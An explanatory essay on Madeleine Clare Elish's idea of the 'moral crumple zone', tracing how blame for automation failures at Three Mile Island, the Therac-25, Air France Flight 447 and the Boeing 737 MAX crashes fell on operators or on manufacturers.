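# Moral crumple zones: who is blamed when automated systems hand control to people

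## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the New York research institute Data & Society, coined the term. She had in mind operators such as pilots, control-room staff and safety drivers, who supervise a machine that does most of the work and must take over when it can't handle a situation. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking down.

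A car's crumple zone folds up in a collision to absorb the force and protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology. By her definition, this person had limited control over the system's behavior, and others misattributed responsibility to them. An accident record can often show how much control the person had. Misattribution is harder to establish because it depends on what the person could and should have done, and most disputes about particular accidents are about that question. Elish adds that a moral crumple zone can arise unintentionally or by design.

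### From autopilot lawsuits to a general idea

The idea grew out of a question about driverless cars. In the mid-2010s, several writers predicted a legal crisis once cars had no driver to hold responsible. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, thought the crisis unlikely, based on the history of the aircraft autopilot. Newspapers were calling such devices "foolproof" by 1916. In 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under the control of a program on punched cards while most of the crew played cards and read. With machines doing so much of the flying, one might expect their makers to have taken on more of the liability.

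A federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, and courts have mostly held to it whether the pilot used the autopilot, ignored it, misused it or acted on its faulty information. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a jet, and the court blamed the pilot, who had not switched on the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had flown into a mountain. The plaintiffs argued that the crew had switched off the autopilot without knowing it because the switch had no guard, but the autopilot's maker won because its manual warned of the danger. Elish and Hwang called the person in this position a "liability sponge", who absorbs the liability for actions spread across a whole system.

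Not all of Elish and Hwang's own cases fit the pattern of blaming the human. After a faulty autopilot threw an airliner about and injured a passenger, a California appeals court put the burden of proof on the airline. In another case, a jury found against an aircraft manufacturer because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. The pilot is often blamed while the employer pays, but a handful of lawsuits cannot show how often either happens. Elish and Hwang argue that pilots tend to be blamed because crashes often destroy the evidence against a machine, and because pilot error is the most convenient explanation for everyone except the pilot. They wanted the law to hold designers and engineers accountable, rather than the machines themselves, and to impose strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on manufacturers who fail to make a system's workings clear to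 its users.

Elish named the idea in a paper for We Robot, a conference on law and robotics. The University of Miami School of Law's announcement, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, dates the talk to April 1, 2016, and lists cases from aviation, nuclear energy and automated warfare. That June, in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), she tied the term to the autopilot study and described pilots as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". The 2019 journal article omits warfare and adds the Uber crash. It also softens the conference abstract's claim that the human component "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties, saying only that it bears the brunt.

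### Three Mile Island

The oldest accident in the article happened at a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that the reactor needed for cooling. The plant shut itself down, as designed. Then a relief valve opened to let out pressure and jammed open, and cooling water drained through it. Some of the backup water was also blocked, because a crew had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

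More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, according to the Kemeny Commission's report on its presidential inquiry, *The Need for Change* (1979). The operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The control panel showed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but nothing on it showed directly that together they meant the water was turning to steam. On Elish's account, no instrument showed the cooling water level either, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

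Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story mentioned the control room's poor design only in its last lines. Twenty years later, a journalist in a television documentary still said that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

That remark is true, and Elish does not clear the operators of blame, but she objects that it is too narrow. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was giving trouble and had kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. As another example of this narrow view, she quotes the Kemeny Commission's statement that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident.

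In context, the sentence refers to more than the operators. The commissioners had just explained that people-related problems meant more than the shortcomings of individuals, and they also named the plant's management and the federal regulator. They agreed that the accident would have stayed small if the emergency cooling had stayed on, but denied that this got to the fundamental causes. They listed poor training, confusing procedures and the control panel. They also described how an engineer at the reactor's supplier had learned that operators in an earlier incident had wrongly shut off emergency cooling. Thirteen months before the accident, he urged that operators be sent clear instructions, but none were sent. The commissioners concluded that an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable". Still, in their preface they attributed the major cause to "inappropriate actions by those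 who were operating the plant" and their supervisors, so a reporter could have found support for either account in the same volume. The operators at Three Mile Island seem to have become a moral crumple zone much more in the headlines and popular memory than in the official inquiry.

### The Therac-25

Elish contrasts her other cases with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

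In March 1986 an operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electrons, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the center's manuals did not explain. The display also indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did. She could not see or hear the patient in his shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor did not work. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. He died of complications five months later.

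Engineers from AECL came but could not reproduce the fault, and reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. Three weeks later the same operator saw the same message, and a second patient died within the month. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, until they could produce the malfunction at will. It happened when someone edited the prescription as fast as a practiced typist would. The software could not keep up, and it set up the beam from a mixture of the old entry and the new one.

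Here the blame went to the manufacturer, AECL. The *New York Times* wrote of a "Computer Mistake" in June 1986, and lawsuits against the company followed. It probably helped that AECL had never blamed the operator. Leveson and Turner report that a few weeks before the first Tyler overdose, AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that neither a malfunction nor "any operator error" could have caused a patient's injury. It had denied the overdose altogether, and by the time it could no longer do so, Hager and the operator had found the fault in the software.

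### When to expect one, and why it is more than a scapegoat

Elish infers from this contrast that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicized accident, when people want an explanation and investigators do not yet have one. The Therac-25 overdoses came to light slowly, and reporters reached the story after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish puts the delay at nearly two years, but by Leveson and Turner's dates it was about one, which weakens the contrast a little.

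Operators are also much easier to blame when they visibly know about the trouble and then do the wrong thing than when they don't know about it. The technician at the Therac-25 could not tell that anything had gone wrong unless a patient complained. The operators at Three Mile Island knew they had an emergency but lacked the information or the authority to deal with it. The pilots of Flight 447 had enough information to react, in Elish's view, but the system had left them badly placed to use it.

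Her remaining condition is that the machine performs as designed. She argues that the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 did so and the accidents happened anyway, whereas the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended. Her description fits Three Mile Island only loosely, because a valve jammed, though the automatic controls around it did follow their design. All of these conditions come from comparing three accidents, so they are best read as conjectures.

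The point about design is also why she says the term means more than "scapegoat". Unlike a scapegoat, a moral crumple zone can form without anyone choosing whom to blame, through the rules that define when a machine counts as working. Under 2011 US guidance on certifying small airplanes, for example, the airplane must stay safe if the pilot recognizes an autopilot malfunction but waits three seconds to correct it in climb, cruise or descent, or one second in maneuvering or approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported those figures. Elish extends the reasoning to airliners, arguing that an autopilot that leaves the pilot the specified time has functioned correctly, so if the airplane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system left that can have failed.

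Her evidence is about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States. She leaves legal liability aside, although she suspects that perceptions influence the law through press coverage and accident reports, and that people who believe they are at fault may never use their legal rights. MIT Technology Review distinguishes who deserves the blame when an algorithm does harm from who actually gets it, and places her research under the second question.

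### How control passes to a person

In most of these cases the trouble comes to a head at a handover, the passing of control from an automated system to a person. A handover can happen in three ways:

- **Announced:** the system signals that the person must now take control (a takeover request), as when an alarm sounded in the cockpit of Flight 447.
- **Silent:** the system stops coping and gives no sign of it, as when a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 drove into a parked van on a European highway while its driver, as Slate recounts, waited for it to brake as it normally did.
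- **Started by the person:** the operator overrides a system that is still running, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they shut off the pumps.

Long before Elish wrote, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people so often do badly when automation hands them control. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. A person has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, but physical skills fade without use. An expert who has been watching an automatic process may have become a beginner again, who overcorrects and makes the plant oscillate. The person also lacks current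 knowledge of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over at once has no time to do this.

Watching the system doesn't make up for this either. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for no more than about half an hour when little was happening. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to check those decisions as the computer makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

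She suggested remedies, including a short spell of manual control in every shift and regular practice on simulators. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. The most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice. Her paper is a brief argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own, but its argument has held up. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

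Bainbridge also looked at designs in which the computer and the person share the work and either can change the split during operation. This is now called variable autonomy. In one experiment she describes, the computer took over decisions once a person steering by hand had one other task waiting, or once three were waiting if an autopilot was steering. Such a design could keep the operator in practice, but it also creates many more handovers. Bainbridge passes on a warning that the person must always know which tasks the computer has and how it is doing them. Otherwise the two will have the same troubles as a human team that hasn't settled who does what.

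### Three senses of "responsible"

Arguments about these accidents often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. Devitt (2023), writing about civilian deaths in war, lists several from the Edinburgh Declaration, a statement on responsibility for AI, and three matter here. Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome. The workers who cut off the water at Three Mile Island had it, although they were only trying to clear a pipe. Moral responsibility is deserving blame for the outcome, and an operator who knew the core was overheating and shut off the pumps anyway would have it. Legal responsibility is having to answer for the outcome in law. In 1969, a New Jersey court held Milton Packin legally responsible for speeding, rejecting his argument that the cruise control, not he, had been driving.

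A person can be responsible in one of these three senses but not the others. A moral crumple zone results when people treat someone who is causally responsible as morally responsible without checking whether they deserve blame. According to Devitt, people deserve blame only if they know the situation in which they are deciding, can intervene, and are free to make the decision. Writers on "meaningful human control", control good enough that outcomes trace back to people who understand their role, set similar conditions. By Devitt's standard, the operators at Three Mile Island have a strong defense, because the control room gave them wrong information and their training had not prepared them to recognize that it was wrong.

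In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) takes from Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, the lesson that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs. He adds that hindsight draws attention to what an operator did wrong and away from what made sense at the time. This is hard to fault as advice to engineers, but as a theory of blame it needs a limit, because it might seem to excuse every operator. Devitt argues that ignorance does not excuse people whose own actions kept them from being informed. That exception does not apply to a control-room operator with a misleading gauge, but it may apply to a safety driver who takes her eyes off the road, in which case it also matters how far the system led her to look away.

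## Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009, and crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later, killing all 228 people aboard. Elish uses it as her second main example, after Three Mile Island, and it is one of the clearest cases of an announced handover. The autopilot cut out, an alarm sounded, and within a minute the two copilots had flown the Airbus A330 into a stall from which they never recovered. Searchers raised the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later, which allowed the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, to reconstruct the flight almost second by second in its final report of July 2012.

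### The autopilot and the control laws

The pilot's stick in an A330 sends electrical signals to flight-control computers instead of moving cables or rods. The computers work out how far to move the surfaces on the wings and tail, using rules called control laws. One of these, normal law, includes limits, called protections, on how far the pilot can pitch or bank the airplane and on its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the airplane stalls. Under normal law, the A330 can't stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back and holds it there.

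The computers switch to alternate law when they can no longer rely on some of their data. The version that took effect on Flight 447 no longer limits the angle of attack. Instead, a stall warning sounds when the angle gets too large, with a synthetic voice saying "STALL, STALL" followed by a noise like a cricket. The stick still raises and lowers the nose much as usual, but it moves the roll controls directly, which pilots rarely experience at cruising height.

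The autopilot, which steers the airplane along a chosen path, is a separate function that runs on other computers. A pilot who switches it off in ordinary flight still has every protection of normal law. Elish conflates the autopilot with these protections, writing that under normal law the autopilot's decisions override the pilot's and describing alternate law as the mode that puts the pilot in control. The distinction matters for blame because pulling back on the stick could not have stalled the airplane if the copilots had lost only the autopilot. They lost the autopilot and the stall protection at almost the same moment, and only the loss of the autopilot set off an unmistakable alarm.

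Both losses had the same cause. The A330 has three Pitot probes, heated tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, from which the computers calculate airspeed. In some high clouds, ice crystals enter a probe faster than the heating can clear them, and the speed reading drops sharply, usually for a minute or two. The autopilot needs at least two of the three speed sources to agree. Separately, one of the flight-control computers' checks triggers alternate law if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. A blocked probe also makes the A330's displayed altitude fall by about 300 feet, although the airplane has not descended.

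### From the alarm to the impact

At about 2:00 the captain left the cockpit to rest, as most Air France captains did at that stage, although the airplane was about to cross a belt of storms near the equator. He had implicitly put the copilot in the right-hand seat in charge. That copilot, who was flying the airplane, was 32 and had 807 hours on the type. The copilot in the left-hand seat, who was monitoring, was 37 and had 4,479 hours. The BEA questioned the captain's choice because leadership passed to the more experienced copilot once the trouble began, without either man acknowledging it. Nobody in the cockpit had mentioned that ice crystals might block the probes.

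At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of the engines. The airplane rolled 8 degrees to the right within two seconds. The flying copilot said "I have the controls", corrected the roll with large movements of the stick and also pulled it back. At this point the two men knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The BEA attributed much of the first pull to surprise. The false drop in altitude may also have led him to try to climb back to his assigned height. The stall warning sounded briefly.

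Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring copilot said "we've lost the speeds" and then called out the change to alternate law. He was right about both. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was essentially to fly with known settings of pitch and engine thrust, but neither man called for it. The monitoring copilot instead read out messages from the central warning screen. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have made the crew think they were in danger of flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

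Meanwhile the airplane was climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute and losing speed. The monitoring copilot noticed the climb and told the flying copilot several times to go down. The flying copilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left-hand display showed the correct speed again. By 2:10:49 the roll was under control and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. The BEA judged that the monitoring copilot's instructions were imprecise but would have been enough for the time being if the flying copilot had fully followed them. The monitoring copilot probably thought the problem was being dealt with. He had gone back to looking for the fault, and now he began calling the captain.

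The stall warning came on again at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The flying copilot set full thrust and pulled the nose up. Neither man mentioned the warning. The airplane also began to shake, which is a sign of a stall on an A330, but the copilots had been trained to associate shaking with excessive speed as well. Four seconds before the warning, the flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows the pilot where to steer, had reappeared on their displays, and it now indicated a climb. The unreliable-airspeed procedure, which nobody had started, includes switching it off. The airplane reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the monitoring copilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so. On an A330, neither pilot can easily see what the other is doing with his stick.

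The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. The airplane was at roughly 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, because the stall was so extreme that all three measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots. Airbus had designed the warning to stop below that speed because the angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading. When the flying copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he seems to have responded by raising the nose again, and the warning stopped. The captain, who had not seen what led to the stall, heard a warning that kept starting and stopping for no obvious reason, and he didn't recognize the stall either.

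A ground-proximity warning sounded at 2:14:17, and the recordings end at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

According to the BEA, the airplane left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can safely fly, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA thought it was probably too late to save the airplane by the time the captain returned. By 2:12, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. But experts cited by the Paris appeal court considered the airplane still recoverable at 35,000 feet. On either view, the crew first had to recognize the stall. Bainbridge had wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds, but the automatic response on Flight 447 was to give the pilots control with less protection than usual.

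### What the BEA concluded and what the press reported

The BEA's evidence supports a strong case against the pilots. They identified the loss of airspeed within seconds but did not use the procedure for it. Student pilots learn stall recovery in their first hours of training. The stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, and one of the pilots had already said that they were climbing and should descend. The controls and engines responded to the crew's inputs throughout. The BEA found it fairly easy to understand why the flying copilot first pulled back on the stick, but could only suggest possible reasons why he kept pulling. Other crews had flown through similar losses of airspeed without crashing. Elish herself writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to fix what she calls a "relatively simple problem".

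Much of the BEA's other evidence weakens that case. Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand or use the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their stall exercises took place at low altitude, where they were expecting the warning. At cruising height, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the warning, a much smaller margin than at low altitude. In the earlier incidents the BEA examined, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant, and no crew had carried out the emergency maneuver for unreliable speed. The BEA therefore expected that other crews might also fail to react to the first, brief warning. It did not say that they would have held the nose up for as long as this crew did.

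The final accident report concludes that a sequence of six events led to the crash. One is the inconsistent airspeed readings, and the other five are things the pilots did wrong or failed to do. The report then explains those events with a list of factors, most of which lie outside the cockpit or in its design. They include gaps in pilot training, the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents, the lack of a clear display of the speed problem, and a stall warning with no visual signal to confirm it.

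A reporter who relied on the first part could write a story about pilot error without misquoting anything. Elish's example is a 2012 CNN story that used the BEA's phrase "total loss of cognitive control" to describe the pilots. The story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the probes. Air France had modified its first airplane on May 30, 2009, the day before Flight 447 took off. The trade press was more balanced. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) began with the iced probes and put the pilots' "inappropriate control inputs" second.

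Elish contrasts the CNN story with a 1986 article about the A320, Airbus's first fly-by-wire airliner, in which an aviation expert promised that the computers would protect the airplane from "any dumb moves by the pilot". The BEA's report suggests that this kind of promise may have done harm in the cockpit. One of its possible explanations for the flying copilot's behavior is that he shared a common belief that the airplane could not stall. That belief was correct in normal law, but it would have made a stall warning seem like a false alarm.

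### The certification argument

Elish traces the blame placed on the pilots to certification rules as well as newspaper coverage. Under these rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it disconnects and leaves the pilot time to take over, as the one on Flight 447 did. Elish argues that the real causes lay in the interaction between the pilots and the automation, but because no certificate covers that interaction, the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

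The guidance she cites applies to small airplanes, so it is weak evidence about an A330. The BEA's report supports her argument better. The Pitot probes that failed had met requirements stricter than the certification standard, but most of the known losses of airspeed had happened in conditions outside the range that the standard covered. The stall warning went silent as its designers had specified.

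Another finding is that the A330 lacks one physical sign of an approaching stall. In a conventional airplane, a pilot has to pull the stick back more and more as the speed drops. The A330 does not require this. Regulators accepted the design because the airplane's protections would prevent a stall, but Flight 447 had lost those protections.

Elish's account needs correcting on one point, because certification did take the interaction into account by making assumptions about pilots. The safety assessment classed a total loss of airspeed as a "major" failure, one level below "hazardous". That rating assumed that a crew would keep the airplane under control by basic flying, then quickly diagnose the problem and follow the procedure. The BEA found that these assumptions did not hold in the accident and said that more work was needed before the rating could be confirmed. It also found that no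 method existed for checking whether a training program was good enough to produce pilots who would respond this way. Boeing's assumptions about pilots later came into question in the same way after the 737 MAX crashes.

I think this makes the certification argument stronger. The engineers had tested the probes and computers, at least against the standards of the time, but had only assumed how the pilots would behave. When the pilots did not behave as the assessment assumed, the failure looked like pilot error.

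### Seventeen years in the courts

The pilots died in the crash, and the criminal case in France was against Airbus and Air France. They were accused of involuntary manslaughter, which covers deaths caused by carelessness, negligence or a breach of a safety duty. Investigating judges dismissed the case on August 29, 2019. Victims' families and pilots' unions appealed, and in May 2021 the Paris appeal court sent both companies to trial.

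The trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus on April 17, 2023, but found four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), a Reuters story. Airbus had not had the suspect type of probe replaced before the accident or combined the airlines' separate reports to see the wider risk. Air France had not reminded its pilots of the earlier incidents. The presiding judge said a "probable causal link" was not enough for a conviction, and the prosecutors had ended the trial by saying they could not establish blame. Both companies remained liable in civil law for the damage. A lawyer for the families complained that the court had called the companies "responsible, but not guilty".

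Prosecutors appealed ten days later. By the end of the second trial, in autumn 2025, they were asking for convictions and the maximum fine. On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted the companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros (*Arrêt rendu par la cour d’appel de Paris le 21 mai 2026*, 2026).

The Paris Court of Appeal found four faults by Airbus:

- **The warning screen.** After the first incidents involving all three probes, Airbus should have added a general message that explained the source of the failure within seconds.
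- **The stall recovery procedure.** Airbus had not introduced this procedure before the accident, and the court held that it would have let the crew react correctly.
- **The "major" rating.** Airbus had underestimated how serious the failure was. A "hazardous" rating would have allowed the regulator to order changes to procedures and training, and to ground the airplane.
- **Information for airlines.** Airbus had the means to warn airlines and their crews about the icing, but its silence and delays held up decisions on training.

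It found two faults by Air France:

- **Training.** The airline's training did not prepare the crew for what happened on Flight 447.
- **Learning from its own pilots.** Air France crews had reported repeated icing incidents in 2008 and 2009. The airline handled those reports badly and did not give its pilots the information they needed.

The BEA's report had covered most of this 14 years earlier, but it explained the accident without finding anyone guilty. The third fault against Airbus fits that report least well. The BEA had found that the European regulator, EASA, also analyzed the icing incidents, confirmed how severe the failure was and decided not to make the change of probes mandatory. The court held that Airbus's low rating had kept EASA from acting, but EASA clearly knew a good deal about the problem, and it was not on trial.

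Both courts found the companies negligent, but they disagreed about causation. The trial court saw no certain link between the negligence and the deaths, whereas the appeal court held that each fault had contributed to them indirectly but certainly. The answer depends on what the crew would have done with better information and training, and the BEA's evidence is consistent with either view. The copilots worked out that they had lost their airspeed readings, so a message naming the problem might only have confirmed what they knew. Or it might have prompted the procedure that neither of them thought to call for. The crew ignored a loud warning for 54 seconds, which makes me less confident that any single warning would have helped. Training seems to me the most convincing link, because it bears on why they ignored that warning.

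Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash and so broke the chain of causes leading back to the company. The appeal court rejected this argument, saying the evidence did not support it. According to the AFP report in Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than the court's own findings that the individual faults contributed indirectly, and it is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account of what the pilots did.

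The convictions are not final, as both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position prosecutors had taken at the first trial. Air France said its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice" (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). The court reviews points of law, and Airbus says it wants a review of the legal questions. But if the court finds fault with the judgment, there could be a third full trial, according to the families' lawyer (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026).

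### What the conviction does to Elish's reading

Elish published her article seven years before the conviction and was writing about how people perceive blame, so a court ruling cannot prove her right or wrong. But whether the pilots fit her definition depends on whether people misattributed responsibility to them, and the appeal court has now ruled that the pilots were not solely responsible. The French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, agreed in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the crash could not be reduced to "an isolated human error". The president of the victims' association, who lost her son, said that the judgment had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

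The court's judgment of the two companies does not mean that the pilots did nothing wrong, because a company can be guilty of contributing to an accident that a better crew would have avoided. The copilots met one of Devitt's conditions for blame, the ability to intervene, because the controls worked, but they did not understand the situation they were in. Whether that excuses them depends on whether their ignorance was their own fault. Their employer was responsible for their missing training and for some of their confusion about the warnings. It is harder to excuse the flying copilot for continuing to raise the nose after his colleague told him to go down, though even then he may have believed he was flying too fast.

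The timing of the blame fits Elish's theory less well. She expects a moral crumple zone to form soon after an accident, before investigators have an explanation. For the first two years after this crash, the only clues to the cause were coded maintenance messages that the airplane had sent to the ground, and public discussion was about the probes. Attention shifted to the pilots after searchers recovered the recorders, and the CNN story that Elish quotes appeared with the final report. The blame followed the most visible evidence, because the recorders had captured every movement of the copilot's stick but not Airbus's decision to keep a failure's rating at "major", which the courts took much longer to reach.

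The pilots never bore the legal costs, because the companies were liable in civil law all along. Some families settled for undisclosed sums. The pilots lost their reputations and were not alive to defend themselves. Each company's fine amounts to a few minutes of its revenue, so the companies' punishment is also mostly damage to their reputations.

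## The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and all 346 people aboard died. In both crashes, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. As with the speed probes on Flight 447, the manufacturer's safety rating relied on pilots to recognize and handle the failure. This time, however, Boeing received most of the blame within months.

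### How MCAS worked

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tend to push the nose up further at high angles of attack. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counter this. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, Boeing needed MCAS to meet a rule that the controls must not get lighter as the airplane nears a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle enough like the previous model that pilots could switch without simulator training.

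MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or "trim" it, with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS could act only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The airplane has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

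A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switches, but this also reset MCAS, which started again five seconds later if the reading was still high. Pulling back on the column normally stops automatic nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled that feature whenever MCAS was operating.

KNKT describes three ways to recover. Pilots could leave the trim switches alone, so that MCAS did not reset, and hold the nose up with the column. They could hold the trim switches long enough to undo each movement completely. Or they could flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor, and trim by turning a wheel by hand. The cutout switches are part of the emergency procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", which Boeing expected 737 pilots to know by heart. In each case the pilots had to take control themselves from a function their manuals did not mention. Boeing had proposed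 leaving MCAS out of the manuals in 2016, reasoning that it ran in the background and needed no new procedure. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had agreed.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The day before the crash, a mechanic replaced the airplane's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at takeoff and stayed on. MCAS activated 12 times before the captain used the cutout switches, three minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began. When he moved the switches back to normal, the problem returned, so he used the cutout again and flew on to Jakarta. He did not write in the maintenance log that the stick shaker had stayed on or that he had used the switches.

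A different crew took off the next morning. MCAS first activated at 23:22:33 UTC, nine minutes and 21 seconds before the flight data recording ended. The captain extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for about two minutes. After the flaps retracted, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and he trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile, the first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed. An air traffic controller who knew of a flight control problem told them to change heading eight times.

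At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without explaining how often he had been trimming. The first officer trimmed too briefly to undo what MCAS did, and the airplane crashed about a minute after he took control. Near the end the force on his column reached 103 pounds, while certification rules allow up to 75 pounds for a short time.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked. On November 7, 2018, the FAA had ordered a flight manual change that described repeated nose-down trim after a false angle-of-attack reading. The change told pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off for the rest of the flight.

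The timeline comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Just after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. MCAS activated at 05:40:00. The first officer suggested the cutout switches 35 seconds later, and the crew had most likely used them by 05:40:38. But the captain had not first trimmed the nose far enough back up, so both men had to pull hard to keep the airplane level.

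The pilots were also flying too fast. The engines stayed near takeoff power because the false data kept the automatic throttle from reducing it, and the crew got no alert about it. The airplane passed its speed limit at 05:41:21. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and said that it was not working, probably because the air pressed so hard on the tail at that speed. About two and a half minutes after the pilots had cut off the electric trim, it was working again, presumably because one of them had turned the switches back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs. MCAS activated at 05:43:21, the airplane dived, and the recorders stopped at 05:43:44, three minutes and 44 seconds after the first MCAS activation.

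The strongest criticism of this crew is that they reversed the one step the FAA had told them to leave in place. But the prescribed method had left them barely able to hold the airplane level, so it is hard to call this simple disobedience. They might have saved the airplane by trimming fully before they used the switches and by reducing power.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The US accident investigation agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined Boeing's safety analysis in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", the same level that Airbus gave to a total loss of airspeed on the A330. The rating relied on four assumptions:

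- Pilots would readily recognize the fault and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, with no special procedure.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to remove any extra force on the controls, for example by trimming.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

KNKT adds that Boeing, following FAA guidance, expected pilots to respond within three seconds. Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they agreed with the FAA's rules and guidance.

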